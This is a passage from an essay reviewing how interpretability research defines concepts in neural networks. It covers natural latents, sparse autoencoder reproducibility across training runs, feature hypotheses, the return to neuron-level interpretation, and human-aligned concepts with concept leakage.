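They divide the observations into at least two parts, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and state two conditions on a hidden variable $\Lambda$. The first, mediation, is that $\Lambda$ explains everything the parts have in common, so that they are independent once $\Lambda$ is known:

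$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda).$$

The second, redundancy, is that either part alone is enough to work out $\Lambda$:

$$H(\Lambda \mid X_1) = H(\Lambda \mid X_2) = 0,$$

where $H(\Lambda \mid X)$ is the uncertainty about $\Lambda$ that remains after observing $X$. The unknown bias of a die mediates between its rolls, but a single roll does not reveal it. The colour of a bicycle is redundant across small patches of a photograph, because any patch of the bicycle shows it. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium meets both conditions. Distant chunks of the gas all have the same temperature, and their molecules are otherwise independent. Wentworth and Lorell call a variable that meets both conditions a natural latent.

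They prove that Alice has her guarantee if and only if her variable is a natural latent. If it is a natural latent, she can read it off either part, so it belongs to the information that $X_1$ and $X_2$ share. Bob's variable must carry all of that shared information, so it determines hers. Conversely, if Alice has the guarantee, it must hold when Bob uses $X_1$ itself as his hidden variable, which he can do because $X_2$ is trivially independent of $X_1$ once $X_1$ is known. Alice's variable must then be a function of $X_1$. Bob could also use $X_2$, so hers must be a function of $X_2$ too, which is the redundancy condition. The theorem also holds approximately when the conditions hold approximately.

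This is an elegant answer to the worry that two minds could predict the same things and have no concepts in common, but it does not solve the problem of noise and price. Suppose a hotel has a thousand reviews, and either half of them is enough to work out how noisy and how expensive it is. If the halves have nothing else in common, the pair (noise, price) is a natural latent. So is the pair $(u, v)$, because each pair is a function of the other. Noise alone is redundant but does not mediate, since the halves also share information about price. The theorem guarantees that Bob has the information about noise, but he may not have a separate variable for it.

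Natural latents do not always exist, either. An exact one exists only if some quantity can be computed from either part alone and the parts are independent given its value. Wentworth and Lorell expect the interesting cases to be approximate. If the parts are single reviews instead of large batches, noise is not even approximately redundant, because reviews R6 to R8 do not mention it.

### The same data, different latents

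If a sparse autoencoder found the one correct set of variables behind a model's representations, training it again should produce the same latents. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights. They paired each latent in one autoencoder with a latent in the other so as to make the pairs as similar as possible overall. A latent counted as shared if it had the same partner whether they compared encoder or decoder weights, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.)

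In autoencoders with about 131,000 latents, trained on a layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the latents were shared between two runs. For Pythia 160M, a much smaller model, 42% were shared with about 33,000 latents. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical run appeared in no other run. Many of these were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1 in an automated test, but its similarity to the latent it was paired with in another run was 0.10. Paulo and Belrose concluded that researchers should treat the latents as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" and not as a list of the features the model really uses.

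*Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025), a paper calling for more consistent autoencoders, replied that this was too pessimistic. The researchers trained Top-K autoencoders on Pythia 160M and reached a consistency score of 0.80. This score is the average similarity of matched latents, not the share of latents that recurred. The average was much higher for common latents than for rare ones, at 0.96 for the most frequently active group and 0.51 for the rarest.

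Song and colleagues also argue that sparse autoencoders can be identifiable in principle. Their argument uses the spark condition, which says that two different lists of activations, each with at most $k$ non-zero entries, never produce the same representation. If two dictionaries meet this condition and both reconstruct a suitable collection of data perfectly, they must be the same apart from the order and scale of their latents. The collection in the theorem has

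$$k \binom{m}{k}^2$$

items, where $m$ is the number of latents. With 16 latents and 3 active at a time, that is 940,800. With 16,384 latents and 64 active, the number has more than 360 digits. The theorem says that this many items are enough, not that a researcher needs them all, and in an artificial test with 16 true features Song and colleagues recovered them almost perfectly from 50,000 items. Still, it offers little assurance about a real language model, where reconstruction is imperfect too. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes it as poorly understood whether trained dictionaries meet conditions of this kind. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, note that classical proofs of recovery typically assume independent activations as well, and real hotels that are noisy are often cheap.

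A latent that fails to recur across runs can still be correct. In another artificial test, Song and colleagues gave an autoencoder 160 latents for 80 true features. The match with the true features was 0.95, but the match between runs was only 0.77. When there are more latents than features, several slightly different vectors can each represent the same feature well, and different runs produce different ones.

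In the largest study so far, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 Top-K autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and 64 active at a time. On average, a latent had a close match in about 75% of the other runs. About 52% of latents recurred in at least 95% of runs, and about 10% in at most 5%. Training for longer reduced the unstable share, but it levelled off at around 8%. Removing unstable latents damaged the reconstructions far less than removing a quarter as many stable ones.

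Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable latents, taken together, span much the same region of the representation space in every run. We would expect this if some of them were like $u$ and $v$, with different runs producing different axes in the same plane. To check that this could happen, they built artificial data from 100 features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Latents for the other 80 recurred in nearly every run, but latents for the 20 recurred only about a quarter of the time. So for some groups of concepts, the region may be identifiable even though no individual latent in it is. Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that this explains every unstable latent.

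They also trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing. Automated descriptions of the latents could still score well, but testing for recurrence revealed the problem, because hardly any latents were stable across a wide range of matching thresholds.

The share of latents that recur across runs depends heavily on the settings. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) trained three autoencoders at each of three sparsity levels on Pythia 70M. With 64 latents active at a time, about 64% of latents in one run had a match in both of the others. With 128 active the figure was 56%, and with 256 it was 3%, partly because most latents in those autoencoders rarely activated. All the runs in this study and in Gerasimov and colleagues' used the same data in the same order, which probably makes recurrence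 look more common than it would otherwise.

Lim and colleagues found that latents with many close neighbours in their own dictionary were more likely to recur across runs. They had expected latents pointing in isolated directions to recur most, since every run would have to find them. Six measurements from a single run were enough to rank a stable latent above an unstable one about 87% of the time. Such measurements could spare researchers from training many autoencoders, but it is not yet clear why latents with close neighbours recur more often.

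Researchers could also get more stable latents by choosing a different autoencoder design. In Gerasimov and colleagues' tests, only 0.3% of latents were unstable in ReLU autoencoders with a sparsity penalty, but these autoencoders captured 83% of the variation in the representations, compared with 89% for Top-K. Paulo and Belrose also found ReLU autoencoders more stable. Song and colleagues found them less stable, perhaps because their ReLU autoencoders had many rarely active latents, which lowered the average similarity.

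### Larger dictionaries

The latents an autoencoder learns also depend on how many it has, which is a further problem. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, compared autoencoders on GPT-2 with between 768 and 98,304 latents by moving latents from a larger one into a smaller one. Some, such as one that responded to the phrase "make sure", reduced the smaller autoencoder's reconstruction error because they carried information it had missed. Others increased the error because they duplicated information it already had, but they could replace similar latents. Some broad latents in the smaller autoencoder had split into several narrower ones in the larger autoencoder, which also had latents that combined several from the smaller one.

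Leask and colleagues illustrate the combinations with coloured shapes. Suppose every picture shows a circle, square or triangle in red, green or blue. Six latents, one for each colour and shape, can describe all the pictures with two active at a time. Nine latents, one for each combination, can do so with only one active at a time. The sparsity penalty favours the second description, just as it favoured merging "green" and "plant-related" in Zheng and colleagues' model of everyday objects. An autoencoder with room for nine latents will therefore tend to learn the combinations, even though colour and shape generated the pictures. The assumption that ruled out rotations favours the wrong variables here because every picture has both a colour and a shape.

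To look for such combinations in GPT-2, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the decoder directions of one with 49,152 latents. It split a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. The parts accounted for only 55% of the variation in the original directions, but a language model given descriptions of a latent's parts picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

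A realist can reply that these results count against sparse autoencoders, not against hidden causes. In the example of the coloured shapes, "blue square" is a mistake only because colour and shape really generated the pictures. But nobody has a list of the true variables for a language model, and Leask and colleagues doubt that any single dictionary size would reveal it. They recommend choosing the size that works best for the task. Song and colleagues accept that perfect agreement between runs is unrealistic, but think claims about causes or safety need latents that reliably recur.

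Even a latent that recurs in every run may not be a hidden cause. The penalty that favours "blue square" does so in every run, so the same wrong latent could appear each time. If L appeared in all 96 of a researcher's autoencoders, that could not be due to the starting weights, but L might still be a blend of noise and price.

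## A concept as a structure inside the model

A latent that blends noise and price is a mistake if concepts are the hidden causes of hotel reviews, but it may not be if concepts are the units the model computes with. Suppose a model that predicts star ratings blends noise and price into a single "city centre" value early on, and its later layers use only that value. Under the second definition, "city centre" is one of the model's concepts and noise is not, even though noise helped produce the reviews.

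This view has practical advantages. Researchers can read every weight of an open model and change any activation, whereas nobody can observe what produced a collection of texts. The view also allows for concepts that nobody can name, because it doesn't depend on what annotators know. And it suits what people usually want to find out about a model, namely why it gave a particular answer. But researchers disagree about what the units inside the model are.

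### What makes a structure a feature

In 2022, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic proposed that features are the properties of an input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They were considering networks with too few neurons to give each feature its own. A small network might represent "dog" across many neurons, but "dog" would still be a feature if a larger network would reliably dedicate a neuron to it.

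It is hard to say how large a network is large enough, and larger networks may draw finer distinctions. Cammarata trained versions of an image model across a 300-fold range of sizes. In the smaller versions, a single neuron responded to many kinds of car, while in the larger ones, separate neurons responded to specific cars. "Car" might therefore count as a feature if the standard is a medium-sized network, but not if it is an enormous one.

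The proposal treats a feature as a property of the input, not as the pattern of activity that represents it. Researchers also use the word for that pattern and for the latents of sparse autoencoders. Using one word for all three makes it easy to assume, without testing, that the latent matches the pattern and the pattern matches the property.

Barez and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which a structure in activation space is a feature for a concept only if its activation both predicts the concept and is causally relevant to it. A direction for noise complaints meets the first condition if its value indicates which reviews complain about noise. It meets the second if changing that value changes how the model responds to those complaints, such as how many stars it takes off. A probe can find a direction that meets only the first condition, because models carry information they do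 not use.

More than one structure can meet both conditions for the same concept. Barez and colleagues give the example of refusal. Researchers have found a direction that makes a language model more or less likely to refuse a request, but structures in other layers, or with other shapes, may also affect refusals. The definition also has a gap. The survey uses "feature" only for representations of human-interpretable concepts, but it also allows concepts that people have no words for. Taken literally, the definition implies that a model could compute with one of those concepts and have no feature for it.

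### Neurons, directions, curved regions and circuit nodes

The simplest candidate for a unit is a neuron. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a neuron stands for blue if it is strongly active on the word "blue", stays near zero otherwise, and changing it moves the model's output towards or away from blue things. Neurons are attractive units because they are special coordinates and because researchers can find them without training anything. But Anthropic (2023) cited polysemantic neurons, such as the one that responds to both cat faces and car fronts, as a reason to think that neurons are not a natural unit for human understanding.

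The usual explanation for such neurons was superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. It can do this by giving each feature a direction instead of a neuron. A space with $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, but for far more that are nearly perpendicular. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine similarity of two random directions typically has a magnitude of about $1/\sqrt{4096} = 1/64$.

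According to the linear representation hypothesis, a model represents a concept as a direction $\phi$, and the projection $\phi \cdot h$ measures how strongly the concept is present. In the strong version, this is the best description of every concept, so that

$$h \approx \sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i,$$

where $\alpha_i$ is the strength of feature $i$. If every $\phi_i$ has length one, reading off the first feature gives

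$$\phi_1 \cdot h \approx \alpha_1 + \sum_{j \neq 1} \alpha_j\,(\phi_1 \cdot \phi_j).$$

The sum on the right is interference from the other features. If 64 others are active at strength 1, their contributions partly cancel and typically come to about $\sqrt{64}/64 = 1/8$, which the model can tolerate. If 4,096 are active, the interference is about as large as the signal. Superposition therefore works only if few features are active at a time, and sparse autoencoders rely on the same assumption.

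In the weak version of the hypothesis, only some concepts have directions like this. The success of probes, steering and sparse autoencoders supports the weak version. Barez and colleagues also list counterexamples to the strong version and call the hypothesis a useful approximation rather than a universal law.

Some concepts seem to need a plane or a curved region. Suppose a model places the days of the week evenly around a circle, with Monday as day 0:

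$$h_t = \cos\!\left(\tfrac{2\pi t}{7}\right)u + \sin\!\left(\tfrac{2\pi t}{7}\right)v.$$

Tuesday and Sunday have the same value, 0.62, along $u$. A tilted direction could separate all seven days, but no single direction can put every day next to both of its neighbours, because the days form a circle and a line has ends. "One day later" is a rotation of the plane, so adding a fixed vector cannot reproduce it for every day. Every point in the plane is a combination of the directions $u$ and $v$, but neither direction is itself a concept of a day.

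A unit can also be a node in a circuit. Barez and colleagues define a circuit as a part of the model's computational graph whose nodes are either components, such as MLPs, or features, and whose edges carry information between them. A unit in a circuit matters for what it does. For example, one well-known circuit uses two attention heads, which are components that move information between positions in a text. The first head records which word came before each word. The second uses that record to find the word that followed the current word earlier in the text, and copies it. This copying is a job the head does, not a property of the text, so the working definition of a concept excludes it.

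CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026), in *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, argues that the field needs a clearer account of what computation in a network consists of, because theories about circuits make very different predictions depending on what a circuit is. Even a correct list of a circuit's nodes would not show how they are connected. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, explain that features have to communicate through the residual stream, which has far fewer dimensions than there are features. Large weights can therefore connect two features that are never active together, and a researcher who infers connections directly from the weights will find one that does nothing useful.

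### The shapes that sparse autoencoders can find

Hindupur and colleagues showed in 2025 that each design of sparse autoencoder makes its own assumption about the shape of a concept, and misses concepts that do not fit. They did this by treating the encoder as a search for the nearest permitted list of activations. If $v = W_{\mathrm{enc}}(h - b_{\mathrm{pre}}) + b_{\mathrm{enc}}$, a ReLU encoder computes

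$$a = \arg\min_{a \ge 0} \lVert a - v \rVert_2^2.$$

A Top-K encoder solves the same problem but also requires that at most $k$ entries of $a$ be non-zero. The constraints on $a$ determine which regions a latent can respond to.

A single ReLU latent has one flat boundary, so it cannot pick out a cluster surrounded by other items. In a Top-K encoder whose offset $b_{\mathrm{enc}}$ is zero, moving $h$ twice as far from $b_{\mathrm{pre}}$ in the same direction doubles every entry of $v$, so the same $k$ latents stay active. Suppose mild and furious complaints lie in the same direction from $b_{\mathrm{pre}}$, with the furious ones further out. No latent in this encoder can be active on the furious complaints and inactive on the mild ones, whereas a ReLU latent with a suitable threshold can.

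The fixed $k$ also implies that every item needs the same number of latents. But a property that varies along one line may need only one latent, while a property that fills a five-dimensional region may need five. With $k = 2$, the encoder would then have one latent too many for the first property and three too few for the second.

Hindupur and colleagues found in experiments that changing the design could reveal new concepts and hide old ones. They built a design whose latents respond to an item's distance from learned points, and used it to find concepts that the usual designs had missed. This design also builds in an assumption, because it favours concepts that form clusters.

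A researcher who chooses an autoencoder therefore also chooses part of a definition of "concept". Retraining the same design with a new seed changes many of the latents but cannot reveal this problem, because every run relies on the same assumption about the shape in which concepts are represented. If a Top-K autoencoder has no latent for furious complaints, the model may lack that concept, or it may represent the concept in a shape that the autoencoder cannot isolate.

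### The strong feature hypothesis

Some research combines the linear representation hypothesis with the assumption that each direction has a single meaning that a person can understand in isolation. These two claims make up the strong feature hypothesis, which implies that a long enough catalogue of directions would completely describe the model. Some researchers have hoped to make models safe by listing every feature and checking whether any is dangerous, which works only if the catalogue is complete.

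One objection is that nobody knows which concepts are simple enough to be entries. Even with a seemingly simple concept like "dog", it is unclear whether "greyhound" is a separate entry, a part of "dog" or a variation on it. The catalogue also has no natural end. A large enough autoencoder could reconstruct every text in its data by having one latent for each, but this would explain nothing.

A network may also contain variables that make sense only inside a calculation. A program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, but the counter does not correspond to anything in the program's input or output. If a language model had such a variable, the texts that activated it might look unrelated. A feature's meaning could also vary with its use. A feature that the model uses to match a verb to a singular or plural subject may seem much narrower to a researcher who looks only at the texts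 that activate it most strongly.

The most serious objection is that a model may know something without representing it anywhere. Barez and colleagues report an argument by Smith that features may not always exist as explicit objects, and may instead emerge from circuits. For example, the chess program AlphaZero may choose one move over another because a search through many continuations rated it higher. The program has to represent its choice somewhere, but it may not represent the reason anywhere. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this kind of knowledge tacit. However, AlphaZero's search is a separate procedure that uses a network, so the example shows that a whole system can have tacit knowledge, but is weaker evidence about what happens inside a language model's layers.

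Defenders can give up the strong linear hypothesis and keep most of the research. To find out whether a model represents deception, a researcher needs only one usable direction for it, which the weak hypothesis allows. The strong hypothesis matters when someone wants to conclude that a model has no dangerous features because the catalogue contains none. Defenders can also accept counters as features, since a counter is a reusable unit of information whether or not anyone could name it from examples. The problem of "dog" and "greyhound" is also less damaging than it looks, because one latent can come closer than another to having a single meaning even if nobody can list all the simple concepts.

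### Several true descriptions of one network

A researcher who gives up on human meanings may still expect a network to have one correct list of computational units, much as a compiled program has the variables its author wrote. Small networks trained to add numbers on a clock face, where 9 + 5 is 2, make this expectation doubtful. They represent each number as an angle, and to add two angles they need products such as those in

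$$\cos(a+b) = \cos a \cos b - \sin a \sin b.$$

A layer of ReLU neurons has no multiplication step. Researchers first described the layer as multiplying, and confirmed this by running every possible input, without explaining how it did so. A later hypothesis was that the neurons approximated squares and used the identity

$$xy = \frac{(x+y)^2}{4} - \frac{(x-y)^2}{4}.$$

A closer analysis found that the neurons together approximate an integral, with each neuron contributing roughly one thin strip of the area under a curve. The layer does multiply, and it does so by adding up these strips. Describing the layer as multiplying and describing it as adding strips suggest different lists of units, and a single strip does not stand for any property of the numbers.

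These networks are tiny, and researchers know exactly what they are for. In a language model it is even less clear that one list is correct. Bushnaq, in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, argues that the features a model thinks in need not form a dictionary for its activations at all. Suppose a model represents the Hotel Metropole as

$$h = \phi_{\text{noisy}} + \phi_{\text{expensive}} + \phi_{\text{central}}.$$

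One later circuit might respond to noisy hotels and another to the Metropole in particular, in which case the model uses both concepts. But the three general directions already add up to $h$, so adding a Metropole direction at full strength would count the same information twice. Training an autoencoder to rebuild $h$ from few latents therefore favors keeping one description and leaving out the other, even if the model uses both.

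Some descriptions are still better than others. The hypothesis about squares was reasonable, but a closer look at the neurons gave evidence against it. Coarse descriptions can also be useful. If a model treats all noisy, cheap hotels alike, a researcher can test it on a few of them and skip the rest, even if "noisy and cheap" is not a variable in the network. Williams and colleagues would judge any division of a network by such uses. This is a drawback for the view of concepts as structures, because "the model's own concepts" has no fixed meaning until researchers specify the kind of description they mean.

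### The return to neurons

Neurons have a clear advantage in this dispute, because every researcher who examines the same model finds the same neurons. For years this advantage seemed not to matter. The philosopher Timo Freiesleben concluded in 2023 that neural networks may well learn human concepts, but that the evidence indicated individual units do not represent those concepts. Measurements from that time supported his conclusion. According to Cammarata, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability in a 2023 study of a small language model, and a project at OpenAI found that only about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by its most generous measure.

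Arora and colleagues compared neurons with autoencoder latents as nodes in circuits. They used gradients to estimate how much each unit contributed to a behaviour, then counted the units a circuit needed. About 100 MLP neurons were enough to control a model's subject-verb agreement. In another task, the model had to go from a city to its state and then to the state's capital. Small groups of neurons handled single steps, such as finding the state, and changing their activations changed the answer. *Literature Review*, a blog post about the paper, attributes the result partly to measuring activations inside the MLP, where each coordinate has its own nonlinear function, instead of the MLP's outputs, where the coordinates are not special.

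Cammarata's essay is about meaning rather than circuit size, and starts with the neuron for cats and cars. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an article in *MIT Technology Review*, reports Cammarata's new explanation that the neuron responds to a V shape that cat faces and car fronts share. When Cammarata retrained the same kind of image model with later improvements in architecture, 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. This result should be read with caution because of an earlier experiment with a new activation function. According to *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)*, a summary of the paper on that experiment, the function raised the share of neurons with an obvious interpretation from 35% to 60%, but may have made other features harder to find.

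Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job, that about 7% have two related jobs, and that researchers do not yet understand 2–4%. Cammarata says these figures depend on how weak an activation must be to be ignored and on what counts as one thing. For example, a *Titanic* neuron's strongest activations are about the ship, but its weaker ones extend to other voyages and to steam engines.

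Many of the remaining puzzles seem to come from what Cammarata calls recursive generalisation. During training, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". This explains how those inputs came to share a neuron, and it counts against the idea that networks pack unrelated things together at random. But it does not identify a property that all the inputs share. The neuron can count as having one concept if a concept is a chain of resemblances, like Wittgenstein's games, but it has at least two if a concept requires a shared property.

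Tigges and colleagues avoid some of this dispute by first grouping a neuron's activations by their role in circuits, then asking whether the texts in each group have similar meanings. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its MLP blocks, called experts. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations at each step raised the model's loss, a measure of prediction error, by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single role or one that mattered far more than the rest, though the researchers accept that some are genuinely polysemantic.

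They also had AI agents write descriptions of the neurons and tested whether the descriptions predicted anything. A judge model used them to tell passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, since the topic of a passage might give away the answer. A harder test was to simulate a neuron's strong activations token by token and put the simulated values into the model. This repaired 73% of the damage from switching the neuron off, relative to the most such a repair could achieve. The agents could also write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This is impressive evidence, because a description that only summarised existing examples would be unlikely to lead to stronger ones.

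Shone and Dunlap studied the outputs of MLP neurons. Whenever an MLP neuron is active, it adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the residual stream. They interpreted these vectors with the J-lens, which estimates how changes at a given layer affect the words the model is disposed to produce. The estimate is an average over many positions in many texts, and Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, warn that some positions add a lot of noise to it. Shone and Dunlap therefore also switched neurons off and moved their outputs to other layers. A neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers, which answers the worry that each layer has its own code. They usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, but most of those neurons represented something related to the fact.

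Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that individual neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did. The neurons also detected harmful text better than keyword searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

Other researchers have questioned how far these results go. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed on each token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even if each neuron has a single function, nobody can follow 286,000 at once. Tigges and colleagues kept 7.8% of the neurons in the chosen experts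 of the model they studied, but they left untouched another expert that processes every token. Counting that expert raises the share to about 18%.

The choice of texts may matter as well. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) would like to see the same tests run on gibberish, on attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, and on patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt. This is reasonable, given how much the apparent meaning of BERT's neurons changed from one collection of texts to another. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals. "Hunch" is too harsh a word for the claim about neurons after the later papers by Tigges and colleagues and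 by Shone and Dunlap, but those papers do not resolve Hilton's objection, which is about whole models. In December, Lindsey (2026) reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted its focus over the past year from decomposing models completely to work that can be used sooner for safety.

Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not among MLP neurons. The residual stream has to carry the output of every layer in relatively few dimensions, so it needs compression much more than the MLP neurons do. Superposition everywhere would create too much interference, and correcting the errors would probably take more resources than superposition saved. If this is right, neurons are good units for describing an MLP, but researchers still need directions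 or something more complicated to describe what passes between layers. However, Turner and colleagues still described the neurons as polysemantic in August 2026.

The new evidence overturns part of Freiesleben's conclusion. Many individual neurons in modern models have roles that a person can describe briefly and use to make correct predictions, and some of those roles, such as responding to the *Titanic*, clearly correspond to human concepts. But a neuron can have a describable role without representing a human concept. Nobody had a word for the V shape that cats and cars share, and the neuron that adds "John" after both a password cracker and a Gospel helps predict the next word without representing anything the two texts have in common. A human concept also doesn't need its own neuron. Facts are still spread over many neurons, and a model that reliably recognizes noise complaints might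 have one neuron for traffic, another for thin walls and a third for guests asking for refunds.

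## A concept as something a person can recognise and name

A neuron that responds to the V shape of cat faces and car fronts has a definite role in an image model, but knowing its value doesn't help someone who has never noticed that shape. Some researchers therefore define concepts by what a person can recognise and name. On their view, a latent is interpretable only relative to a person. For example, an explanation containing the word "intraepithelial" may be exactly what a doctor needs but mean nothing to the patient.

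*Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2023) gives the fullest statement of the view that a concept is something a person can recognise and name. It starts from a weakness of explanations that don't use names. In its example, a model accepts a photograph of a red sports car. Software can highlight the pixels that mattered most, but they don't show whether the model responded to a car, to something red or to something sporty. The word "red" would remove the ambiguity if it meant the same thing to the reader as it does in the model.

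### Two observers

In Marconato and colleagues' account, hidden factors $g$, such as the objects and lighting in a scene, produce a photograph $x$. A model turns $x$ into latents $m$. A person looking at the same photograph describes it with concepts $h$, such as an object's colour and shape, and has names only for these concepts.

The person's concepts need not match the hidden factors. Someone who is colour-blind may be unable to tell two wavelengths of light apart, even though the difference between them helped to produce the photograph. Most people can tell that an apple is ripe by its redness, but redness is part of the apple's appearance, not a cause of that appearance. The causes are biological processes in the tree, which few people who buy apples could describe.

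The requirement that a person can recognise and name a concept separates this view from the view that concepts are hidden causes. A method that recovered every factor behind a set of apple photographs, with a proof of identifiability, would give a shopper a list of unfamiliar biological quantities. A latent for redness would be far more useful to the shopper, even though redness is not one of those factors.

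The working definition leaves open to whom a property has to be meaningful. On this view, it has to be meaningful to a particular person. This is awkward for most existing research because labels usually come from crowdworkers or public datasets. A good match with these labels shows that the latents suit the people who wrote the labels, but a radiologist may use the same words differently.

### Transferring names

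Suppose the person has a set of knobs, one for each of their concepts, and a display of the model's latents. For hotel reviews, one knob might set how noisy the room was and another how much it cost. If turning the noise knob changes one latent in a way the person can follow, they can call that latent "noise". Marconato and colleagues call this name transfer. Researchers rarely have such knobs, so they collect or construct labelled items and look for latents that match the labels.

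Names carry over safely if the latents are aligned with the person's concepts. For each latent $m_j$ that is supposed to be interpretable, there must be one human concept $h_{\pi(j)}$ such that

$$m_j = \mu_j(h_{\pi(j)}, n_j),$$

where $n_j$ is random error and the function $\mu_j$ meets two conditions. The first is disentanglement. As long as $h_{\pi(j)}$ stays fixed, $m_j$ must not change, however far the person turns the other knobs. The second is monotonicity. As $h_{\pi(j)}$ increases, the average value of $m_j$ must always rise or always fall.

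Disentanglement depends on how a latent responds when someone changes an item, not on what it correlates with. If noisy hotels tend to be cheap, a latent that tracks noise perfectly will also correlate with price. It still counts as disentangled, because cutting a hotel's price without changing the noise doesn't change the latent.

A latent can depend on noise alone and still be hard to interpret. Suppose a person rates noise from 0 to 4, and three models each have a latent that depends only on that rating.

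| Noise, as the person rates it | Latent A | Latent B | Latent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (silent) | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 (deafening) | 9 | 2 | 2 |

All three latents are disentangled, but only A is monotonic. A person who has turned the knob once or twice can guess how A will change next. B carries the same information in a scrambled order. It is highest when the noise is moderate, so a reader who takes a high value to mean a noisy room will be wrong. C has lost information, because a value of 2 could mean that the room is silent or deafening.

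C has a good name, "how far the noise is from middling", and it is aligned for someone who thinks in those terms. The two conditions test whether a latent fits the concepts a person already has, so the result can differ from person to person.

The second condition allows a latent to fall as noise rises, because the person can see its direction on the display. Alignment also rules out a mistake that inference equivariance allows, in which a user swaps the latents for complaints and praise but still predicts every output. The user can tell which latent is which by turning the complaint knob and watching the display. Two latents may share a name, as when a model records temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit.

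Some concepts need several latents together. For instance, a model might record an object's position as a distance and an angle, when the person thinks in terms of left, right, up and down. In such cases, Marconato and colleagues match a block of latents to a block of concepts. They no longer require the mapping to be monotonic, but it must be reversible, and the person must be able to work out how it behaves. They have no formula for what a person can work out, and suggest user studies to find out. The mapping for a block that mixed nose shape with sky colour could be reversible, but few people could follow it.

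Concepts can also affect one another. Someone who heats a piece of metal expects its colour to change, so the colour latent should change along with the temperature latent. If the latents are aligned, it will, because heating the metal changes its actual colour. But if someone raises the temperature latent directly, and nothing inside the model connects it to the colour latent, the colour latent stays the same. The result then differs from what the user expects, even though both latents are named correctly.

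Marconato and colleagues do not think alignment guarantees understanding, since people misread good explanations when they are tired or have too much to take in. They also think imperfect alignment can be enough, since people communicate well enough while disagreeing slightly about what words mean. A model that sorts ripe apples from unripe ones, for instance, needs a latent that matches "red" on apples, but how that latent behaves on blue things hardly matters.

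### Concept leakage

It might seem that enough labelled examples would guarantee alignment. A latent trained on thousands of correct shape labels ought to mean shape.

Marconato, Passerini and Teso, in *GlanceNets* (2022), tested this on sprites, simple white figures on a black background. They trained models with full labels for shape, size and rotation, on images in which all three varied but the sprite was always close to the centre. Then they moved the sprites around and had a linear classifier decide whether each one was within a fixed distance of the point (0, 0), using only the latents the models had learned. The right answer depended only on position, so latents that contained only shape, size and rotation would have been no better than guessing.

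They did far better. On a scale from 0% for guessing to 100% for perfect classification, a concept bottleneck model scored 80% and a model based on an autoencoder scored 98%. The scale is

$$\text{leakage} = 2\,\lvert \text{accuracy} - \tfrac{1}{2} \rvert.$$

The paper gives this formula for a second experiment. If it also applies to the sprites, the accuracies were about 90% and 99%. Researchers call the effect concept leakage, meaning that a latent contains information about something other than the concept on its label.

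The second experiment repeated one by Mahinpei and colleagues with handwritten digits. The models learned one latent for "4" and one for "5" from images of those digits only, and a linear classifier used the two latents to classify the other eight digits as odd or even. The bottleneck model scored about 28% and the autoencoder about 30%, equivalent to accuracies of 64% and 65%.

The digit latents are less clearly at fault. A latent that accurately measures how much a drawing looks like a 4 should be higher for a 9 than for a 0, and such differences help to separate odd digits from even ones. Marconato and colleagues observe that when concepts depend on one another in this way, better latents for 4 and 5 carry more information about the other digits, so extra labels make leakage worse. The sprites are a stronger case, because moving a square doesn't change its shape.

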